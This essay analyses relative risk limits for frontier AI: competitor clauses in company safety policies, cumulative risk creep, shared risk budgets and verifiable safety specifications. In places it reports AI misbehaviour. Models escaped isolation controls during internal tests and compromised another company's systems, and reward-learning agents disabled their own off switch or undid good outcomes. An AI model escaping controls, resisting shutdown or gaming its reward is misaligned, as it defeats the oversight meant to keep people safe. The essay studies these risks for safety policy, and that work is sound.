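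Under Meta's February 2025 policy, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model, so its rating can depend on what competitors' models can do. Suppose three companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same weapon. None of the three is essential, so Meta could conclude that its own model is not critical, however dangerous all three are. The same reasoning would clear both of Parfit's gunmen, because either one's shot would have killed the victim without the other's. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

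xAI had also published a policy by October 2025, but the survey doesn't include it among the six companies whose policies refer to competitors.

The EU's Code of Practice is ambiguous about comparisons with competitors' risk. A company that signs it could in principle try to write a competitor's risk into its own criteria for acceptable risk. Williams and colleagues think the Code allows comparison with open models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker protection against misuse or loss of control.

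The Code does accept another kind of comparison, letting a company skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risk unacceptable, which rules out a reckless competitor's system. The provision works like the French railway rule, but it also requires the reference model to be safe enough.

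### Can a company measure its competitors' risk?

To use one of these exceptions properly, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably.

Companies struggle to judge the risk of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. It would have to judge a competitor's model largely from public statements, which may be incomplete or exaggerated. A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and others have no obvious effect on a model's answers.

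The final step depends on the type of harm. If AI models sometimes give dangerous medical advice, the number of victims grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues think it even less likely that a second careless company would leave the total risk unchanged. Each system adds its own chance of escaping, and escaped systems might share code or strategies.

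Companies also have a financial reason to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Williams and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept the practice as standard without much more analysis and public discussion. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. A company that lowers its safeguards could also face greater legal liability, because its earlier precautions against a harm would make it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

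In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards on site. If every frontier developer allowed this, inspectors could compare companies using evidence that the companies don't have about one another.

### Limits that apply to everyone

By late 2026, the leading companies were discussing rules that would bind all of them. In September, Amodei had proposed common limits on the pace of AI. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised proposals that would combine collective action by developers with government measures.

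On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each limit before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, whereas common rules would let each developer know what its rivals have to do. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify the threshold or what would count as passing.

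An agreement like this would greatly reduce the risk that the competitor argument can justify. In the earlier example, a rival has a 90% chance of deploying if the careful developer holds back and a 50% chance if the developer goes ahead. With the rival's risk at 5%, the careful developer could accept up to 2.1%, so its system, with a 1% risk, passed. If common rules brought the rival's risk down to 1%, the limit would be 0.4% and the same system would fail. If the rules stopped the rival from deploying at all, the limit would be zero.

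Common rules could also trigger Anthropic's promise to match its competitors or delay if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk of their most capable models. A single developer outside the agreement could undo this, because the others could again cite a careless rival as justification.

The companies also need a way to tell when a system has reached a limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The other tests matter because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became more dangerous. A limit that developers can get around would also give each of them reason to suspect the others of doing so.

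Even a reliable measure would have to cover unreleased systems, because they can also cause harm. OpenAI acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A company that compares its new model only with its competitors' released models could therefore leave out the most dangerous systems in the world, including its own.

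## Do relative limits allow total risk to keep rising?

Suppose a regulator approves an AI system because it adds little to existing risk. Once the system is in use, its risk becomes part of the baseline, so the regulator compares the next system with a slightly more dangerous world. This baseline drift can raise total risk to a level that nobody would have approved at the start, even if every decision stays within the relative limit.

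The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a series of models that each add too little risk to cross a company's threshold but together add a great deal. Ziosi and colleagues list the same build-up as an open problem in AI risk management, because companies use different baselines and have no common measure of the total risk they have added. They classify it as a failure to put accepted ideas into practice rather than a scientific disagreement.

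### Many small additions

If each release carries an independent, one-off 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the total risk from n releases is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Releases at 0.1% each | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |

A limit of 0.1% per release would reject an AI system with a 1% chance of causing extinction, but it would approve ten systems with a 0.1% chance each, which together carry a risk of about 1%. This total assumes that the systems fail independently. If 500 such systems shared a single possible flaw, their total risk would still be 0.1%.

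The LessWrong critic who compared AI developers to careless pandemic laboratories pointed out that a company can get around such a limit by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Five successive versions that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk would pass, even though a single model that adds 0.5 points would fail. More developers also means more steps, so ten companies that each add one point a month would together add about ten. The critic noted that a regulator could limit how fast a developer adds risk, but had not seen anyone propose this.

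Total risk rises faster if each model raises the yearly risk. In the earlier example of terrorists who want to start a pandemic, the yearly risk was 0.10% with web searches alone, and the regulator allowed each model to add up to 0.1 percentage points. Suppose a new model comes out every year and adds the full 0.1 points to the previous year's risk. After ten years, the yearly risk is 1.1%, and the chance of a pandemic at some point in the decade is 6.3%, compared with 1.0% without the models.

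### An allowance that grows

The drift is worse if the allowance is a proportion of the existing risk. Suppose the first model has a 0.1% risk and each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the last one accepted. The permitted risk after k steps is 0.1% × 1.1^k, which doubles about every seven steps. The last column assumes one-off, independent risks.

| Steps after the first model | Risk of the newest model | Total risk from all models so far |
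|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 0.98% | 9.4% |
| 48 | 9.7% | 66% |

The 1% AI system would be nine times too dangerous to be the second model, but it would pass at the 25th step.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. This is correct if each new model may increase risk by a fixed percentage of the baseline. If each may add a fixed amount instead, the permitted risk grows linearly, which is slower but still has no built-in limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This prevents compounding, but small additions can still accumulate.

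No developer has published a 10% rule, but a vague rule could work like one. OpenAI's clause on competitors forbids changes that "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. An extra 0.1 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.1% but raises a risk of 10% by only a hundredth of its size. People who judge what is meaningful relative to the existing risk will accept larger additions as that risk rises.

### Following the laxest rival

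Some companies have promised that if they lower their safeguards because of a careless rival, they will stay safer than that rival. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade, and a fourth enters with a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the total rises from 3.0% to 12.7%. The original three could then loosen their safeguards until each posed a 9% risk and still be safer than the newcomer. That would raise the total to 32%, an increase twice as large as the one the newcomer caused.

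Williams and colleagues describe this as a single defector triggering a sudden fall in standards, because the least responsible company effectively sets the industry's standard. That company needn't be especially reckless. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it considers the model's benefits, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Companies that compare their models with Meta's could then weaken their own safeguards.

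Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in counting the risk expected from competitors' future systems. Each company might act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Not every developer can keep a promise to be safer than its laxest rival, because at least one must be the laxest. That developer either hasn't made the promise or is breaking it, and how much risk the others can take under the promise depends on how much it takes.

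OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this. In the example, the first developer to raise its risk from 1% to 9% adds seven percentage points to the total. So a company that applied the condition honestly would follow its rival only if it misjudged how much risk it was adding. Such mistakes are likely because companies know little about each other's safeguards and because, as Williams and colleagues argue, matching a rival rarely leaves total risk unchanged.

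Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this kind of race in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that companies deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Similar systems are also more likely to share flaws, in which case one more launch adds little risk. A company's claim that it adds little risk could therefore be most accurate in the industries where companies are most likely to deploy too early.

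But the same model also gives companies a reason to delay, because they can learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk themselves. Williams and colleagues mention other reasons not to follow a careless rival, such as a reputation for safety that attracts customers and staff.

### When AI makes waiting more dangerous

AI can also raise the background risk that developers use to justify more AI risk. In Binder's model, the highest acceptable AI risk is δ/(δ + ρ), where δ is the annual background risk and ρ is the annual rate at which safety research lowers the AI risk. If δ is 0.1% and ρ is 10%, the highest acceptable AI risk is about 1%.

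Now suppose that the AI systems already in use make engineered pandemics and other disasters more likely, so that δ rises to 1% and the limit rises to 9%. A system with a 5% risk, which is five times the old limit, would now pass because earlier systems made other disasters more likely.

This can happen without anyone cheating. In the model, launching sooner is the best response to a higher background risk, but humanity is still worse off than it would be with a lower one. If the AI risk starts at 10%, the best launch date gives humanity almost a 97% chance of ending up safe when the background risk is 0.1%, and a 90% chance when it is 1%.

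Developers who helped raise the background risk may be able to lower it by withdrawing their older models or restricting who can use them. If they could bring it back to 0.1%, waiting 23 years would again be the better plan. They therefore shouldn't count a danger as background if they could remove it without launching anything.

### Have companies loosened their standards because of rivals?

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it was lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses because of a particular rival's model. The closest case is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is good evidence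 that competition weakened a safety policy, but weaker evidence that companies copy each other's safeguards, because Kaplan was talking about how fast rivals were moving.

Companies have given other reasons for weakening or sidestepping their commitments. According to Gallagher, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. When critics said in 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its framework required, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

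Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers an outside review that found leading companies backing away from some safety protocols. Gallagher plausibly blames competition for the general pattern. But a company in a hurry has a reason to weaken its own safeguards even if its rivals' are excellent, so the pattern doesn't show that comparisons with rivals' risk led companies to back away.

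Standards have also become stricter. Nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. That is a large addition in a close race, and it is evidence against the idea that competition can only push standards down. However, it took a serious incident to bring about the change, and a rule for extinction risk can't rely on learning from the first disaster.

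### When refusing a small step achieves little

The best defence of relative limits is that refusing a step that adds little risk does not reduce the risk already present. Kaplan, quoted by Control Plane Labs, made a similar point about pausing when he said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". For example, if 500 releases each carry a 0.1% risk, the total risk is 39%, and cancelling one release lowers it by only 0.06 percentage points. If the cancelled system would have helped doctors cure a common disease, cancelling it might well do more harm than good.

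Williams and colleagues note that people occasionally reason this way in biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. Those laboratories are overseen much more strictly than AI developers, so someone outside them can decide when enough laboratories are doing the work.

The defence is sound if the existing risk is beyond the company's control, the estimate of added risk is accurate, and the release won't lead others to take further risks. The first condition often fails when the existing risk comes from the company's own past releases. Suppose one company makes 50 of the 500 releases. Each looks negligible on its own, but a policy of making none of them would lower the total risk from 39.4% to 36.3%, which means about 250 million fewer expected deaths. The company can choose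 such a policy even though it decides on releases one at a time.

A regulator with authority over all 500 releases should judge them together, like a government that can stop several developers at once.

Background risk can also fall, which makes a limit proportional to it stricter. Kapoor and colleagues argue that estimates of added risk should anticipate how people will improve their defences, sometimes with help from the same AI models. For example, background risk falls if defenders repair software flaws faster than new models help attackers find them. This is more encouraging for cybersecurity than for loss of control, where nobody knows whether better defences would keep up with more capable systems.

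### Stopping the drift

The table compares five remedies with the four ways in which total risk can rise.

| Remedy | Many small additions | Growing allowance | Following a lax rival | AI-raised background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline frozen at a date | Works only if the most dangerous model determines the risk | Works | Works | Works, but can prolong a dangerous wait |
| Absolute ceiling on total AI risk | Works | Works | Works | Works if it covers indirect risks, with the same drawback |
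| Cumulative budget shared by all developers | Works | Works | Works for developers who join | Works if it covers indirect risks, with the same drawback |
| Expiry date on exceptions | No effect | No effect | Makes the fall temporary | No effect |
| Disclosure and higher-level approval | Helps if someone adds up the reports | Makes it visible | May slow it or spread it | Little effect |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI models create risks beyond those from earlier technologies such as search engines. In the pandemic example, a regulator who always compared new models with web searches would never let the yearly risk rise above 0.20%, because the terrorists use only the most helpful model. The risk over ten years would be 2.0% instead of 6.3%. But a fixed baseline doesn't limit the total risk from systems that might each escape control independently.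 If each of 500 such systems added 0.1% to the risk of a world without AI, the total would be 39%.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a frozen baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage, and that those developers couldn't keep to it for long without industry-wide standards.

A more serious problem arises if the world really has become more dangerous. In Binder's model, suppose the background risk has risen to 1% a year and nobody can bring it down, but the regulator keeps the 1% limit that was right for the old background risk. Starting from an AI risk of 10%, humanity would wait 23 years for that to fall to the limit, and its chance of ending up safe would be 79% instead of 90%. Freezing the baseline discourages people from raising the background risk, but it makes things worse if they raise it anyway.

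A regulator could keep the limit on added risk and also set an absolute ceiling on total risk. With a limit of 0.1% per release and a ceiling of 1% on all AI risk together, developers would have to stop after ten releases that each added the full 0.1%. The ceiling has to apply to the total because 500 systems at 0.1% each would all comply with a ceiling of 1% per system. This requires estimating total risk, which is harder than comparing the risks of two models.

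A ceiling on total risk can also block a launch that would make everyone safer. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 5% risk, and another developer has a system with a 1% risk that would probably displace it. The second developer should be free to launch, even though total risk will be above the ceiling either way. The rule could make an exception for launches that lower total risk, but the developer would have to show that its system would really displace the rival's.

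In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI proposes shared limits on capability that would rise over time. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". I think that goes too far. A limit on capability can rise without risk drifting upward if developers show at each step that the probability of catastrophe is still below the same fixed figure. But the proposal needs such a figure, because without one, a safeguard that people consider sufficient today could become the starting point for accepting a weaker one later.

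**A shared budget.** Governments could divide a fixed amount of risk among developers in advance, instead of approving releases until the total reaches a ceiling. If the budget were 1%, ten developers could have about 0.1% each, and a developer planning five releases could use about 0.02% on each. (For larger risks, adding −ln(1 − p) for each release is more accurate than adding its probability p, and is exact if the risks are independent.) The 1% AI system would use up everyone's share. Developers would gain nothing by dividing a release into smaller steps, since the steps together would use as much of the budget as the whole release.

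The budget needs a time period. If it were 1% and reset every decade, the risk over a century would be 9.6%. Someone would also have to decide how much newcomers get and whether developers can sell unused shares. If the shares went to whoever launched first, the budget would encourage a race.

No such scheme seems to exist for AI. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, but divides it among the components of a single AI system. Developers might also worry that setting up a shared budget by themselves would break the law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of US antitrust law may deter them from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. A government that ran the budget could remove that obstacle, at least for companies under its control.

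None of the competitor clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from company policies specifies when the stricter safeguards return. In the example with four developers, suppose the newcomer with the 10% risk goes out of business. If the other three stay at 9%, the total risk is still 25%, but if their exceptions expire and they return to 1%, it falls to 3%. An expiry date would force them to justify the exception again, though they could keep renewing it as long as they could point to a careless rival.

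Expiry doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that developers can't revise their design decisions once a model's weights are public. It also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases the danger more in larger models than in smaller ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects comparisons with a developer's previous open model as a basis for releasing the next one.

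Anthropic now needs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' risk. The board might refuse a launch that the chief executive wanted. But the board sees only its own company's decisions, and a 0.1% risk will look as small to the board as to the chief executive. Some organisation has to collect the companies' reports and add up the risks, preferably one with the power to stop further releases.

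OpenAI has promised to publish any exception it makes. That is better than secrecy, but it can also lead other developers to use exceptions of their own, because the announcement would give every one of them the evidence they need to do so.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company from falling behind its peers, but if the whole industry loosened its standards, the commitment would loosen too. Comparing each company with the industry's best practice instead of its baseline would raise standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers' policies and finds that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

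Companies can also prepare to lower the combined risk, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises them to be ready to do so by the time it becomes unacceptable. For models it runs on its own computers, a company could retire an old one whenever it releases a new one. In the pandemic example, that would help only if the company also strengthened the new model's safeguards, because otherwise the terrorists would switch to it.

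## Writing a relative limit into a verifiable specification

Under all the rules so far, people read a risk estimate and decide whether it is low enough. In a guaranteed-safe AI system, somebody would have to write the limit in mathematics for the verifier. Koessler and colleagues outline a relative limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

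Let P1 be the probability of catastrophe if the system runs, and P0 the probability if it doesn't. An absolute limit requires P1 ≤ ε. A relative limit requires

P1 − P0 ≤ ε

### Predicting the world without the system

To check an absolute limit, the verifier needs only an upper bound on P1. If the bound is too high, at worst the verifier rejects a safe system. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to err towards including too many possible effects.

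Verifying a relative limit also requires a lower bound on P0, the probability of catastrophe without the system, because overestimating P0 makes the system look better than it is. The world model therefore has to err toward overestimating the risk with the system and underestimating the risk without it. It also has to cover what competitors would do if the system never ran.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to include people in a world model without predicting what they will do. The model lists possible behaviours, and the verifier checks that the system is safe under all of them. This suits an absolute limit but causes problems for a relative one. Suppose a rival has a system with a 5% risk and may deploy it. If the verifier uses the worst case for P1 and the best case for P0, the calculation treats the rival as deploying only when the new system runs, so even a perfectly safe system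 appears to add five percentage points of risk. If the rival's behaviour is instead held the same in both futures, the safe system adds no risk, but any reduction in risk from displacing the rival is not counted. Counting it requires a probability that the rival would react, which a proof can't supply.

Small errors in the two estimates can also be larger than the difference between them. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percentage points, and the estimated risk is 5.05% with the system and 5.00% without it.

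| Errors in the estimates | True risk with the system | True risk without it | True added risk, in points | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05% | 5.00% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Both 0.5 points too low | 5.55% | 5.50% | 0.05 | Yes |
| First 0.5 points too low, second correct | 5.55% | 5.00% | 0.55 | No |
| First 0.5 points too low, second 0.5 too high | 5.55% | 4.50% | 1.05 | No |

In the last row, each estimate is wrong by only about a tenth, but the added risk is 21 times the estimated amount. To rule this out, the verifier would need both estimates to be accurate to within 0.025 points, or about half a percent of their size, whereas Ord allows for an error of a factor of three in his estimates.

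The second row is more encouraging because an error that affects both futures equally cancels out. But errors about how competitors would react don't cancel, since they would react in only one of the two futures.

### Added harm and net harm

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a plan to build guaranteed-safe systems with funding from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One of the sample specifications is a relative limit:

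P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not have been if it did nothing) < 1 in 10,000

The formula compares the two futures under the same chance events, which helps shared errors cancel. But it isn't the same as P1 − P0, because it counts the harms the AI causes without subtracting the harms it prevents.

The difference matters for the AI system with a 1% chance of causing extinction. In an earlier example, launching that system cut a rival's chance of deploying from 90% to 10%, and the total risk fell from 4.5% to 1.5%. The system easily passes a limit on P1 − P0, which is minus three points. Under the ARIA formula, it fails. There is about a 0.96% chance that it would kill everyone in a world that would otherwise have survived, which is roughly 95 times the limit. (This assumes that the launch never prompts the rival to deploy when it would otherwise have held back.)

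Both versions are defensible. The ARIA formula protects people who would have been safe without the AI, whereas a limit on the net change allows their deaths if the AI saves enough other lives. Somebody has to choose between them before the verifier can check anything.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop agents from causing damage while pursuing a goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline, and compares three baselines in small simulated worlds.

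The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, and the agent receives a penalty even though it did nothing wrong. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of distance from the baseline. Under the third, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so taking the dish would not have reduced it.

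An AI system that had to keep extinction risk at its launch-day level would have a similar incentive. It would be responsible for dangers that other companies and governments created later, and a capable enough system might comply by interfering with those companies and governments.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Using it solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats the sushi either way. But in another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation. Most versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

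A limit on added risk wouldn't penalise an AI system for making the world safer, so it gives the system no reason to undo its good work. But if the limit applies to net risk, the system could still use up the benefit. If it cut the risk from pandemics by two percentage points, it could add 2.1 points elsewhere and stay within a net limit of 0.1. Counting only losses can also backfire in other ways. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With an inaction baseline, the agents disabled it under two of the measures when the penalty covered only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also covered gains.

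The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. The calculation has to include later effects, because putting a vase on a moving belt does no damage until the vase falls off.

One drawback of stepwise inaction as a risk limit is that every earlier action becomes part of the baseline. In the experiments, small harms still add up because each penalty is subtracted from the agent's total reward. A limit on each action keeps no running total, so a thousand actions that each add 0.001 percentage points of risk would all comply, even though together they would carry about the same risk as the 1% system. The specification would need a cumulative limit to stop this baseline drift within a single AI system.

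Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no extra harm compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Similarly, if an AI system controlled a power grid that would fail without it, the ARIA formula would allow almost any harm that a blackout would also have caused.

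A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a default for every task. Dalrymple and colleagues want guaranteed-safe systems to have a trustworthy backup that can take over if the main controller has to stop. Where such a backup exists, its behaviour would be a more sensible baseline than inaction. No backup exists for a whole industry, so when a company compares launching with holding back, it still has to describe what its rivals would do.

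### Who chooses the number?

The people developing these methods mostly leave others to choose the tolerable probability. A system qualifies under Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set", and the definition doesn't restrict what that set contains. They argue that a written specification would help outsiders object, because a developer would have to state every assumption behind its safety claim and a regulator could challenge each one.

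Dalrymple uses 1 in 10,000 only as an illustration and elsewhere writes the limit as "p%". The 2024 plan included a "sociotechnical gate", in which diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risk and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. The gate was meant to ensure that expected benefits exceed expected risks. This test differs from either kind of limit because a system with a high risk could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. ARIA (2024) also invited researchers to build tools for these deliberations.

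ARIA has since changed the programme's direction, moving £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for verification. Ammann explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The plan still includes limits on harm relative to doing nothing, and the question of how the people affected should settle acceptable levels of risk.

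The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects sharing £22 million. Vilkinsons (2026), whose company works on the programme, notes in *Safeguarded AI* that the new plan steps back from using machine learning to build world models. A relative limit on catastrophe would depend most on those models. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and a verified bound on extinction risk by then seems very unlikely.

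*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how to bound harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Several theories may fit the evidence, and averaging their estimates of harm could hide a danger that only the correct one predicts. It is safer to use the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory, and to block an action if that estimate exceeds a threshold, C. With high probability, the true risk is no higher than this estimate, provided that the correct theory was given some probability at the start and the cut-off for plausibility is low enough.

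C is again a free choice. Bengio and colleagues tried several values in a simulated game in which an agent takes up to 25 actions, any of which might cause an explosion. With C at 10%, even a guardrail given the true odds let the agent die often, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each carry a total risk of 93%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a C of about 0.04%. Making the guardrail more cautious by including very implausible theories led it to block almost everything.

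Later work also separates estimating the risk from deciding how much risk to accept. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on a non-agentic "Scientist AI", describes a guardrail that acts when the probability of harm crosses "a specified threshold". LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, has published a formal safety case for such a system. The system is trained only to estimate probabilities, and even perfect estimates wouldn't determine what probability of harm people should accept.

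The committee method could in principle also bound the difference in harm between launching and not launching. Each theory would predict the harm in both cases, and the guardrail would use the largest increase that any plausible theory predicts. But once a launch happens, no evidence can separate two theories that differ only about what a rival would have done without it, so a cautious guardrail would have to keep using the one less favourable to launching.

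### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

A verified bound also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a catastrophe X according to whether the argument for its safety, A, is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's assumptions hold. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system has at most a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction in a year, but the world model used in the proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong. The total risk then depends almost entirely on how dangerous the system would be if the model were wrong.

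| Risk if the world model is wrong | Upper bound on total risk | Compared with the proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1% | About 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times higher |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times higher |

The first row uses the same figures as an example in *Probing the Improbable*. Its total is just above Ord's best guess at the natural extinction rate, 1 in a million a year. Proving a bound of 1 in a trillion would barely change any of these totals. If a wrong model means a 1% risk, the chance that the model is wrong would have to be below about 1 in a million to meet Stuart Russell's suggested limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

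That level of reliability would be extraordinary. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Only some serious flaws lead to retraction, and a model of rival companies and unprecedented AI systems is probably harder to get right than a typical biomedical paper.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular problem and its calculations. Formal verification can make mistakes in the calculations very rare, but it doesn't test whether the theory and model are adequate. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Formally verifying their calculations would not have caught that omission.

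A second, independent argument helps much more than a tighter proof. If two world models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But two models trained on the same data could easily share a mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. Their reply compares two futures, as a relative limit does, and it works because no plausible mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe. Advanced AI could plausibly cause catastrophe in several ways, so the unknown risks with and without it don't cancel. If a wrong world model meant that running the system raised the risk from 1% to 11%, a 1 in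 1,000 chance of that error would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, regardless of what the verifier had proved.

### Which comparisons could a verifier check?

A limit based on natural risk is the easiest to specify. Once people have agreed on a rate, a period and the share of natural risk that AI may add, the limit is a fixed number and the verifier needs to consider only one future. The verifier can't make those choices or judge how far to trust the world model, so people have to. For a limit as low as 1 in a billion a year, their judgment of the world model matters more than the proof.

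A verifier could check small parts of the claim that AI reduces other dangers. For example, it could test whether an AI screening agent lets through fewer dangerous sequences than the existing process when both screen the same DNA orders. It couldn't establish that the agent would help end the time of perils, or that the perils would otherwise last another century. How much weight to give future people, or an 80-year-old's chance of a longer life, is a moral question.

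A developer can partly check the comparison with competitors if they cooperate. Dalrymple points out that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, might allow developers who distrust each other to verify one another's systems. A rival could prove that its system met a specification without handing it over. But such a proof wouldn't show whether the rival would have held back if the first developer had, so displacement would remain a matter of judgment.

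These proofs would be more useful for enforcing a common absolute limit. If every developer had to prove that its system met the same limit, nobody would need to predict what the others would have done. Dalrymple's original plan aimed for such an agreement, and suggested that developers might accept it if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.
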